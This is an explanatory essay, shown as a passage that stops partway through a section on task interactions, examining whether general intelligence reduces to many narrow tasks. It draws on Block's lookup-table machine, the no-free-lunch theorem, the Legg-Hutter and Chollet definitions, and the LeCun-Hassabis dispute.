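# Does general intelligence reduce to many narrow tasks? Task mappings, interactions between tasks, and the evidence on transfer

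## What does it mean to reduce general intelligence to many narrow tasks?

General intelligence is the ability to do well on a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about what that ability consists of. One view is that it is a large set of narrow skills, each turning a certain kind of input into a certain kind of output, and that a mind with enough of them is generally intelligent. The opposing view is that these skills come from a capacity to learn, which a list of skills leaves out. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, finds both views among the pioneers of AI. Marvin Minsky defined the field in 1968 as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence in a human. John McCarthy's conception, as paraphrased in a later survey, concerned tasks that the machine had never met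 and had not been prepared for.

Two systems can both translate French into English, play chess and book trips, but be built differently. The switched system has three models, one trained on translations, one on chess games and one on travel bookings, and a switch that sends each request to the right model. The joint system is a single model trained on a mixture of the same data. Suppose the two give the same answers to every request of these three kinds. The question of whether general intelligence reduces to narrow tasks is, on a larger scale, whether any remaining difference between two such systems matters, and for what purpose.

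### Tasks, mappings and systems

A task consists of a kind of input, a kind of output and a way to score the output. For a task t, X_t is the set of inputs and Y_t is the set of outputs. In French-to-English translation, X_t contains French sentences, Y_t contains English sentences, and a bilingual reader might score the output. In chess, the inputs are positions and the outputs are legal moves, but the score comes only when the game ends. Booking a trip takes many steps, and the input at each step is everything the system has received so far, including the request, the web pages it has opened and the traveller's replies.

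The task mapping f_t: X_t → Y_t is the function a system carries out from the task's inputs to its outputs, well or badly. Two systems can have different mappings for the same task. If a system picks its outputs partly at random, as most language models do, the mapping gives the probability of every possible output for each input. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) write this as p(output | input) in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*.

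A narrow system is built or trained for one task or a few similar ones. A general system does well on a wide range of tasks, including some it was not trained for. Official usage is looser. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the term "general-purpose AI" to systems that can perform a wide range of tasks or that developers can adapt to do so, and gives self-driving cars as an example of narrow systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) even includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to related problems like finding where a small molecule binds. Under this wording, a system that switches between a thousand models would qualify on breadth alone, even if it failed at every task for which it had no model.

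Any bundle of task mappings is also, formally, a single mapping. Let T be the list of tasks, and define f(x, t) = f_t(x) for every t in T and every x in X_t. The function f contains exactly the original mappings, and fixing t recovers each one. Radford and colleagues, who built the language model GPT-2 at OpenAI, do the same with probabilities. They argue that a general system should model p(output | input, task), because it may have to handle the same input differently depending on the task. The task can also be specified in words. They cite earlier work in which a training example was a single sequence made up of the words "translate to french", an English text and its French version.

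Both sides can therefore agree that an intelligent system computes a function, but that fact supports neither position. A function specifies which output goes with which input, but not how the system arrives at the output or how much experience it needed to get there. For example, multiplying a number from 1 to 99 by 1, by 2, and so on up to 12 can be treated as twelve small tasks. One program stores twelve tables with 1,188 entries in all, and another uses a multiplication algorithm. Both compute the same f(x, t) over those 1,188 cases, but only the second can also multiply by 13. A programmer can write and check the tables one at a time, and an error in the sevens is no evidence of an error in the eights. In the second program, a fault in carrying digits would cause errors across many of the tasks. The dispute is over this kind of separability: whether people can specify the mappings one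 by one, whether a system can learn them one by one, and whether separate tests of them add up to a test of the whole.

### Four claims

"Reduces to" can stand for at least four different claims.

- The behaviour claim: one could list everything a general system does, task by task, and leave nothing out.
- The construction claim: engineers could build a general system from parts that they made separately, each for its own task.
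- The mechanism claim: the general minds that exist do in fact consist of such parts.
- The measurement claim: scores on separate tasks tell us how general a system is.

Barack and Jaegle's *Extended Intelligence* (2022) comes close to the behaviour claim. It defines intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. On this account, intelligence is specific to particular tasks and belongs to an agent together with its surroundings. But a disposition covers more than past performance. A student who is good at mathematics could solve problems she has never seen. The behaviour claim's list of tasks must therefore include ones nobody has attempted, and it has no obvious end.

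The essay *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* examines the same claim with a "subtraction test". It supposes that we have every capability developers promise from artificial general intelligence (AGI), but in separate narrow models, and asks whether anything of value is missing. The essay suggests that most arguments for generality come down to a wish for some specific capability, and it counts adaptability and transfer learning among these. Counting them makes it easy to find nothing missing, but "learn whatever task comes next" has no fixed X_t or Y_t, so it is not a narrow task, and a list that includes it is no longer a list of narrow tasks. The essay partly acknowledges this difficulty. It compares a system with 1,000 capabilities and no transfer between them to a system with 100 capabilities that extend to slightly unfamiliar domains. It argues that which is worth more depends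 on whether the smaller system can keep using each newly mastered domain to reach a more distant one.

Evidence about behaviour does not settle the mechanism claim, as Barack and Jaegle explain. A mechanism is defined by its parts, what they do and how they act on one another. Two people may have quite different brains without differing in intelligence, so intelligence cannot be any one mechanism. The switched system and the joint system, for example, have the same dispositions on three tasks but different mechanisms.

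Barack and Jaegle unintentionally offer an encouraging example for the construction claim. A battery, a wire and a socket together are disposed to light a bulb, though no one or two of them are. Separately made parts can thus have a power together that none has alone, as long as someone connects them properly. In a 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed something similar for AI, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. Chollet's later textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, denies that this can work: "there is no path from a collection of task-specific skills to general intelligence." He argues that once a task is fixed, engineers can get as much skill as they like by adding data or hand-written rules. With nearly unlimited examples, even a program that looks up the most similar past case could play video games at a superhuman level. This is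 a good reason not to infer generality from skill, but a weaker reason to think that no assembly of skilled parts could be general, since one of the parts might be skilled at training new ones.

The argument is strongest against the measurement claim, and Chollet had already used it that way in 2019. When a person plays chess well, we rightly infer a broader ability, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used general intelligence to learn it. We can't infer the same from a chess program, because its designers may have done the learning. Adding more tests does not solve this by itself if developers can prepare for them. Chollet's examples are GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tests whose tasks every developer knew in advance. Designers of human intelligence tests, by contrast, assume that the people who take them have not practised.

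Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, finds weaknesses in both kinds of definition. Those based on performance can be so loose that existing systems pass them trivially, while Chollet's, which he made testable with a set of abstract grid puzzles called ARC-AGI, can end up measuring aptitude for that sort of puzzle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current systems as "jagged" because they excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. This could support the reduction, since a system can evidently have some skills without others. But it also poses a problem for the measurement claim, because a tester cannot assume that a system that does well on hard tasks will also do well on easy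 ones.

### One method or many

The essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* makes the mechanism claim more precise by setting out two hypotheses. On the compact view, some methods that are not composed of narrower ones solve problems efficiently across real-world domains, though not necessarily in every domain a mathematician could invent. On the ensemble view, such methods either do not exist or are hopelessly inefficient, and a general problem solver works by choosing and combining narrow ones. Several domains may share a narrow solver, and some may need more than one.

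The two views lead to different expectations about transfer, which is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. If the compact view is right, getting better at prediction in one domain should reliably improve prediction in many others. Those gains may not carry over if the ensemble view is right, and a system will have to learn most new domains separately.

The essay leans towards the ensemble view, though with little confidence, because of evidence from the human brain. Damage to one region of the visual cortex can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer defect impairs object recognition but spares face recognition. At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones; by nine months they are better with human faces. But the essay also reports that in people born blind, the visual cortex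 is used for other tasks, such as reading braille. This flexibility makes the evidence ambiguous. Specialised circuits might make up general ability, or a general learning process might produce them after enough practice.

One reader objected in the comments that two hypotheses were too few. A system could apply one process to everything, run a fixed stock of special-purpose processes, or build special-purpose processes as new tasks come along. The essay's author replied that the ensemble view mostly referred to the third kind. This is a large concession, because a procedure that can make a narrow solver for any new task is itself general. Transfer would also look different in such a system. The author said that improving the building procedure mostly helps the system learn its next domain faster, and does not make it more accurate in domains it has already learned. The objector also noted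 that some knowledge is local on any view, such as familiar arrangements of chess pieces, which are no use in Go.

### How a neural network learns

The modern evidence comes largely from neural networks. A network is a function f_θ(x) with a long list of adjustable numbers θ, called weights, that set how strongly its units act on one another. The loss L(θ) measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over the training examples. The gradient ∇L(θ) gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight increases. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size, and repeats this over many batches of examples. The switched system has three lists of weights, each with its own loss, while the joint system has a single list that is trained to reduce L_translation + L_chess + L_travel, so a step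 that improves its chess may also improve or worsen its translations.

Pretraining is the first long stage of training, on a large and varied body of data that nobody sorts by task. A language model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Radford and colleagues write the probability of a text as the product of these predictions, p(x) = ∏ p(s_i | s_1, …, s_{i−1}), and training raises that probability for real text. They trained GPT-2 on slightly more than 8 million web documents.

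Fine-tuning uses the same gradient descent as pretraining to continue training the network on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as questions paired with good answers or a law firm's contracts. Because the network already has much of what it needs, a few thousand examples may be enough, where training from scratch would take far more.

Reinforcement learning does not require a correct output for the model to copy. The model tries an answer or an action, a scoring procedure returns a reward (for example, for winning a game or writing a program that passes its tests), and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of language models usually apply it after pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent improvements to training stages after pretraining, together with extra computing power at the time of use.

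### Where one task ends and another begins

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, distinguishes two ways that AI systems become good at tasks. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task specifically, much as engineers design a separate appliance for each use of electricity. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can do new tasks with little or no training on them by drawing on its experience of other tasks. His examples were programs that play StarCraft or Go for the task-based approach, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 for the generalisation-based approach. He expected task-based training to achieve a lot where data are plentiful. He thought it was much less promising for a job like running a company, because there are few chief executives to learn from and every decision depends on a wide context.

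GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA, a reading comprehension test, when given a document and questions about it. It matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using the test's more than 127,000 training examples. This is evidence about where the skill came from, but it leaves open the choice between the compact and ensemble views, since a network might acquire skills by generalising and still keep them in separate circuits.

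Ngo regards his two approaches as parts of a spectrum because the division of work into tasks "can be quite arbitrary". His example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that trained by playing against itself and then faced human opponents with different styles. One can call this a single task, or two tasks with generalisation from one to the other. The choice matters little here because the two are so similar.

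Whether GPT-2's ability to translate counts as transfer depends on where we draw the boundary between tasks. If predicting web text is one task and translating French is another, then any success at translation without further training is transfer. But Radford and colleagues also print passages from the training data in which a French phrase appears beside its English meaning, including a politician's remark quoted in French and then translated. If these passages count as examples of translation, then the same success comes from practice on scattered, accidental examples, even though the model's weights, training data and score are unchanged.

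Whether a system shows transfer depends on where we draw the boundaries between tasks. If "respond well to the request" is one task, a general system has only ever practised that task, so nothing it does counts as transfer. But each correct translation of a new sentence is transfer if every distinct input is its own task. A claim about transfer therefore means little without a description of the training data, the test and how far apart the two were.

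Chollet attempts to grade that distance with degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every position does not generalise at all, because no position is new to it. An image classifier trained on many photographs of cats and dogs shows local generalisation when it sorts new ones. Broad generalisation extends to unforeseen situations across a whole domain, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and extreme generalisation extends to new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet also asks whether a situation is new to the developers as well as to the system, because developers who can foresee a situation can build in the solution. Applying the scale still requires a decision about what counts as a domain. Chollet classes a fully self-driving car as broad generalisation because no designer can foresee everything that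 happens on a road, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* classes it as a narrow system because it only drives.

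## Can logic or mathematics alone settle the question?

Two well-known arguments would settle the question without anyone having to decide where one task ends and another begins. The first is that general intelligence trivially reduces to narrow tasks, because someone could in principle list everything a system does in a table of inputs and outputs. The second is that a theorem about learning makes a general mind impossible, so there is nothing to reduce.

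### A machine that converses from a table

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that a machine could, in theory, hold a conversation by looking up every reply. The philosopher Ned Block worked out the idea in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to attack a definition of intelligence based on Alan Turing's test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the version of the definition Block thought hardest to refute, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

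Block's machine relies on the fact that there are only finitely many strings of sentences that a person can type in an hour. A very large team goes through them and keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine picks at random a stored string that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine picks a string that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. To keep the replies convincing, Block suggests, the team might model them on what a particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha, would have said.

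The machine carries out a single task mapping, in which the input is the whole conversation so far and the output is the next sentence. Because its table covers whole conversations rather than separate questions, it includes behaviour that looks like learning. For example, an interrogator could spend ten minutes explaining a card game she has just invented and then ask the machine to play it. The machine would play sensibly because the team had foreseen that explanation along with all the others.

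Block nevertheless concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the only intelligence on display is the programmers'. His general doctrine, which he called psychologism, is that two systems can be alike in everything they do and would do, but only one of them is intelligent, because they process information differently. Block claimed only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up stored conversations, are not good enough. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their psychology turned out to be very unlike ours.

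The table supports the behaviour claim, at least for conversations of limited length. But if Block is right, a system could have every mapping and still lack intelligence, so general intelligence would have to be more than a set of mappings.

Block thought a machine's intelligence could be its own rather than its designers'. If engineers build in general methods of learning and problem solving, what the machine then works out is its own achievement, much as our intelligence is our own even if our parents did a lot to produce it. But if the table machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that exact pun for that point in the conversation. Chollet makes a milder version of this point when he complains that the designers of chess programs may have done the learning.

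Block also denied that he was giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. We already treat performance as evidence that can mislead. Suppose Jones plays two grandmasters at once and holds his own, but we then find out that he has been copying each one's moves against the other. We no longer take his play as evidence of intelligence, although the moves are the same.

According to a later objection, the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. It only repeats what its programmers told it to say, like a suitor reciting poetry that a friend whispers to him. This diagnosis is plausible, but it does not rescue the reduction, because a list of inputs and outputs would reveal neither how the machine processes its answers nor where they came from.

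### The size of the table

Suppose a system receives inputs of 100 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000^100 = 10^400 possible inputs, and a complete table needs an entry for each. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Even if every atom could hold one entry, storing the table would take the atoms of 10^320 such universes.

Most of those inputs are gibberish, so a fairer count would include only meaningful ones. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them are meaningful. Five such sentences make up 100 words, which gives (10^15)^5 = 10^75 inputs. That is fewer than the atoms in the universe, but far more than the roughly 10^50 in the Earth. Ten sentences give 10^150 inputs. For an hour's conversation of 100 sentences, Block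 calculates 10^1500 strings.

Block describes a smaller design, a branching tree in which the programmers write only one reply to each thing the interrogator might type. If the interrogator types half of the 100 sentences, the tree still has 10^750 branches. He also suggests limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, which would reduce the table for 100-word inputs from 10^400 entries to about 10^293. He admits that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion, because the point of the machine is "to substitute memory for intelligence."

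None of this troubled him much, because he was arguing against a definition, and a single conceivable counterexample can refute a definition even if nobody could build it. (He added, not very seriously, that the tapes might fit inside a human head if matter were infinitely divisible.) This is a fair defence of his own argument, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the table to show how actual minds work or how engineers could build a mind.

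The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search. One could therefore add to the definition that an intelligent system must reply sensibly without such an explosion. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. He also doubted that humans meet the condition. Our own methods might need exponential search too if the problems were long enough, and we may manage only because the ones we face are short.

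Still, the calculation shows that any feasible system must exploit structure that the table's entries share. A table that answers a yes-or-no question about each of 10^400 inputs would take 10^400 bits, while a neural network with a trillion 16-bit weights stores 1.6 × 10^13 bits. The network can do well across so many inputs only if a great many answers follow from the same stored numbers. For example, the few lines of the multiplication program described earlier yield the products of about 10^20 ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers.

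This does not show that the system has a single general mechanism. The multiplication routine exploits what multiplications have in common, which is no use for translating French. A system with a thousand compact routines, one per domain, and a switch to choose among them would also be vastly smaller than the table. The count rules out storing every case separately, but it does not favor the compact view over the ensemble view, because a system could still store a separate method for each domain.

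### The no-free-lunch theorem

The argument that no mind can be general rests on the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert published the version for learning from examples in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search and optimisation the following year. For the learning version, suppose each of a finite set of inputs has a true label of 0 or 1. A learner sees the correct labels for some of the inputs and predicts the rest. By the theorem, if every possible labelling is equally likely, every learner has the same average accuracy, 1/2, on the inputs it has not seen.

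An example with three inputs, a, b and c, shows why. Each input is labelled 0 or 1, so there are 2^3 = 8 possible labellings. Suppose a learner sees the labels of a and b and must predict the label of c. The table compares a learner that always predicts 0, one that copies b's label, and one that predicts the opposite of b's label.

| Labels of a, b, c | Always 0 | Copy b | Opposite of b |
|---|---|---|---|
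| 0, 0, 0 | right | right | wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 0 | right | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | right | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 0 | right | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| Accuracy | 4/8 | 4/8 | 4/8 |

A more sophisticated rule does no better. Every labelling can be paired with another that agrees with it on a and b and differs on c. The learner gets the same data in both cases and makes the same prediction for c, so it is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same pairing works for any number of inputs.

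The result depends on the assumption that all eight labellings are equally likely. Suppose instead that b and c usually match, with a probability of 0.2 for each of the four labellings in which they match and 0.05 for each of the other four. The learner that copies b is now right 80% of the time, the one that predicts the opposite of b is right 20% of the time, and the one that always predicts 0 is still right 50% of the time.

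The theorem applies to narrow systems as much as to general ones. Suppose the three inputs are all photographs that a system has to sort into cats and dogs. If every labelling were equally likely, even a specialist in cats and dogs would do no better than chance on the next photograph. Nobody could learn anything from experience in such a world, so the theorem can't show that specialists are possible and generalists impossible.

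Real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi, Keefer Rowan and Andrew Gordon Wilson made this reply precise in 2023, using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that prints x and stops. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a very short program prints them, whereas a typical sequence of a million coin tosses has no program much shorter than itself. There are few short programs, so fewer than one string in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than the string. If we chose data uniformly at random, fewer than one data set in a million would therefore compress by more than 20 bits. The data sets people work with often compress far more than that.

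Goldblum and his colleagues argue that neural networks share this bias toward simple patterns. They found that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated domains, and that language models were more likely to generate low-complexity sequences even before training, when their weights were random. If they are right, one bias can be useful across many domains, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that each domain needs its own learner. This gives the compact view only limited support, because a bias toward simplicity may help a little everywhere without being enough to learn chess or French efficiently, and most of what a good chess player knows may still be specific to chess.

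### Definitions that weight the problems

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already built the same idea into a definition of intelligence in 2007. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ^π

Here Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1, and μ is one of them. The agent acts in the environment, which sends back observations and rewards, and V_μ^π is the total reward that agent π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, in bits. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. An environment with a complexity of ten bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a complexity of twenty bits has a weight of about one in a million.

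Because the weights are not uniform, the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply, and some agents score higher than others. But the measure is a little less broad than it seems. With just two environments, of 10 and 12 bits, an agent that earns 0.9 in the simpler one and nothing in the other scores 0.9/1,024, or about 0.00088. This specialist scores higher than an agent that earns 0.5 in both, which gets 0.5/1,024 + 0.5/4,096, or about 0.00061. There is also no general procedure for computing K, and its value depends on the programming language chosen. Legg and Hutter's sum is a list of separate scores, so it fits the behaviour and measurement claims well enough, but nobody can complete the list. The sum also does not distinguish a single mechanism from a collection of them.

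Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of skill acquisition, which is meant to take into account that the table machine's solutions are built in. In simplified form, a task on which a system reaches the required skill contributes GD / (P + E) to its intelligence. GD is the generalisation difficulty, roughly how far the solution goes beyond what the training experience shows. P stands for priors, the part of the solution that was in the system from the start, and E is the information it took from experience. Suppose that two systems become equally good at a task with GD = 0.5 and end up behaving identically. One had the whole solution built in, so P = 1 and E = 0, and it scores 0.5. The other had P = 0.1 and E = 0.15, and it scores 2.

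The definition turns Block's remark that the intelligence belongs to the programmers into something measurable. But as with Legg and Hutter's definition, someone has to decide which tasks to include. Chollet includes only the kinds of tasks humans deal with, and accepts that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

Some researchers would rather drop the concept of intelligence and keep generality. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define the generality of a model M as its expected performance, E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)], where f_M(t) is its score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of meeting each task. They contrast this with "realism", the assumption that a model's scores come from a hidden property, intelligence. They represent intelligence as a list of k numbers, I(M), and each task has a function that turns this list into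 a score.

To argue against realism, they imagine engineers who design robots for handball, badminton and polo. They claim that no finite I(M) could capture the incompatible demands of the three sports, but their own definition permits one. If k = 3, I(M) can consist of the robot's scores in the three sports, and each function can return one of them. With no limit on k, realism is true of any system over any finite list of tasks, because I(M) can list the system's score on each task, just as a table can record any finite stretch of behaviour. Evidence could refute realism only if k must be much smaller than the number of tasks.

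Dhar and colleagues make a stronger argument when they warn against relying on averages. A model that fails only on trivial tasks and one that fails only on the hardest may have the same average, though nobody would use them in the same way. They therefore plot success against difficulty and define a second measure of generality as 1/S, where S is the spread of the model's successes along the difficulty scale. A model that succeeds up to some level and fails on everything harder counts as more general than one whose successes are scattered. This measure works only for systems of similar ability. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond has S = √(1/12), or about 0.29, and one that solves everything up to difficulty 100 has S of about 289, so the much weaker system would count as a thousand times more general.

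### General or universal?

The no-free-lunch theorem often comes up in arguments about artificial general intelligence. In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes quotes a podcast interview in which Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, uses the theorem to conclude that an AI literally good at everything cannot exist. Richards acknowledges the main qualification, which is that the proof concerns all possible tasks, a very different set from the tasks people care about. He offers no proof for the tasks people care about, only the intuition that no single system will ever fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat about your grandmother's latest visit.

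Byrnes replies that "general" has two meanings. "In general, Boston has nice weather" allows for exceptions, while a general proof of a theorem does not. He argues that artificial general intelligence needs to be general only in the first sense. He then changes the tasks on Richards's list. Instead of a system that folds proteins and manages traffic, he asks for one that could *build* a system for each task. It would not be outlandish, he suggests, to expect the young John von Neumann, a famously versatile mathematician, to build either system if he had the relevant literature, a computing cluster and thirty years.

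According to Byrnes, the skills needed to fold proteins and to direct traffic may not overlap at all, but the skills needed to work out what kind of system would do each job, and then build it, overlap a great deal. This answers Richards's intuition well, because it explains how one mind could be behind many unrelated abilities without storing them all. But it is also a claim about transfer, and Byrnes gives little evidence for it beyond von Neumann and the suggestion that we ask a successful start-up founder how many different things they had to figure out.

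A similar argument took place in public in December 2025. As The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and we only think of ourselves as general. For example, he said "we suck" at chess compared with computers because we don't have the memory to explore a large tree of possible moves. He added that computers mastered calculus decades ago, but robots still can't do what any cat can.

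Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, because there is no free lunch, any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning. But he wrote that a general architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and today's large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step procedure. He thought it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, than that they play it imperfectly.

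Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is not enough to establish his conclusion. An ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but it learns nothing until someone writes a learning program for it. The ability to run any procedure has little to do with intelligence, unlike the ability to find the right one from a reasonable amount of experience. His point about the invention of chess is better because it concerns what people have done with tasks they did not evolve to perform.

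In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), denying that humans have either general or universal intelligence. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, our finite memory, time and attention limit us to an infinitesimal fraction of possible problems. "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots," they write, "not because we lack them." They add that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that many animals can do things we can't, such as navigating by echo.

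The count of possible problems is correct, but it does not help distinguish more general systems from less general ones. Even with only ten yes-or-no questions, there are 2^1,024, or about 10^308, different rules that assign a yes or no to each possible set of answers. Every physical system, from a thermostat to the largest neural network, can store only a tiny fraction of these rules. The Carlsen example shows that people are not the best possible chess players, but a general system does not have to be the best at anything.

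Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks will have almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should beat it. This is true if the energy spent on one task does nothing for the others. But if learning one task helps with the next, each task benefits from more than its own share of the energy. They acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure and can hurt when they compete. The argument therefore depends on evidence about which happens more often.

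They also cite proofs that planning is intractable in the worst case, and infer that there is no reason to expect a system that can handle arbitrary environments to need little computation. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, this counts against a system that must succeed at everything, but a system that handles the planning problems people usually face might never meet the worst case.

In place of artificial general intelligence, they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure progress by how quickly a system picks up new skills. They note that the proposal is closest to Chollet's, except that they object to the word "general" and to using human performance as the standard. The goal is surprisingly broad for a paper that favours specialisation, since a system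 that could learn to outdo people at everything they do would be general by most definitions, including the one used here. They also do not say what makes a task useful, which matters because the restriction to useful tasks keeps their own list from becoming infinite.

### Disagreements that evidence could settle

A good way to find out whether a dispute is about words is to ask what each side expects to observe. LeCun and Hassabis both expect computers to beat Carlsen, and both accept that a finite system has to specialise somewhat. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that humans can do, or quickly learn, "a wide range of incredible things". Whether to call this "general" is a question about the word. They reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, because researchers who believe that humans are general may aim merely to imitate them. That is a sensible reason to choose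 terms carefully, but it isn't evidence that the two sides disagree about what humans can do.

Whether a team of specialists counts as an AGI is also a question about words. Richards points out that society is good at many things because it can call on different specialists, and he wonders to what extent one would call such an arrangement an AGI. Byrnes says he absolutely would, if it is a single AI that can call on tools and other AIs and build new ones when those are not enough. Goldfeder and colleagues want to build the strongest specialists and combine them into larger systems where necessary. They could all be describing the same machine and disagree only about what to call it. Whether such a system would work is a factual question.

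The two men are also closer on current systems than their exchange suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January both doubted that today's large language models were a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis described current systems as "nowhere near" it. They differ more over what comes next. Hassabis said at Google's I/O conference later in the year that AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. LeCun maintained that existing language models are not intelligent, because a system shows intelligence when it solves new problems without prior training. Hassabis's forecast can be checked against events, provided that people agree beforehand on what would count as AGI.

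LeCun's case against language models includes a short calculation, but mathematics alone can't show whether its assumptions hold. If a model errs with probability e at each token, and an error ruins everything after it, then an answer of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)^n. For e = 1%, this is about 37% at 100 tokens and less than one in 20,000 at 1,000 tokens. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they write that the errors of such models diverge exponentially with length. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. A model that notices and corrects a mistake violates the second assumption, and only experiments can show how often this happens.

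The claim that specialists win can also be tested, by training one system on two tasks and comparing it with a specialist in each. Goldfeder and colleagues predict that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry will not match a specialist at either, and they cite AlphaFold as an example of what focus can achieve. The result will depend on how the experimenter divides the resources. If each specialist gets as much data and computing power as the broad system, the specialists have twice as much between them. If the specialists instead split a budget equal to the broad system's, the broad system will do better whenever the tasks share enough to make up for any conflict between them. A fair test should report both comparisons.

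Chollet's definition and SAI suggest another experiment, since both concern how quickly a system learns. One could train a system on ten tasks, then on a hundred, and count how many examples it needs to learn a new task at each stage. If the number falls even for tasks that seem unrelated to the earlier ones, the system has learned something general. Byrnes's claim about builders could be tested in a similar way, by training a system to design solutions in some fields and checking whether it gets better at designing them in others.

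Goldfeder and colleagues make an exception to their prediction, writing that a broad system might match the specialists if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by routing different inputs to different sets of weights. This may well be true, but then the broad system's success would not refute them unless someone also examined the system internally and found that it used the same parts for different tasks.

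## What is lost when a problem is split into separate tasks?

Specialists can each do their own task perfectly and still produce a bad result together. Suppose the travel model in the switched system is split into one model for flights and another for hotels, and a traveller has a meeting on Monday afternoon. A flight arriving on Sunday evening costs 80, and one arriving on Monday morning costs 100. A hotel room costs 230 from Sunday or 200 from Monday. If the traveller lands on Sunday and has no room until Monday, they pay another 90 for somewhere to sleep.

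| Flight arrives | Room from | Flight and room | Sunday night without a room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Sunday | 310 | 0 | 310 |
| Sunday | Monday | 280 | 90 | 370 |
| Monday | Sunday | 330 | 0 | 330 |
| Monday | Monday | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The flight model picks the flight for 80 and the hotel model picks the room for 200. Each model would get full marks if tested separately, but their combined choices make the most expensive of the four trips. A system that chose the flight and the room together would have found a trip for 300 instead of 370.

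Critics of the reduction argue that a list of tasks always leaves out interactions between them, where the best way to do one task, or the value of doing it, depends on how another is done. The seriousness of this objection depends on how common and strong these interactions are, and on whether one more narrow part could handle them.

### How tasks bear on one another

In a hand-off, the output of one task is the input of another. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If she finds the wrong data, even a flawless analysis will not answer her question.

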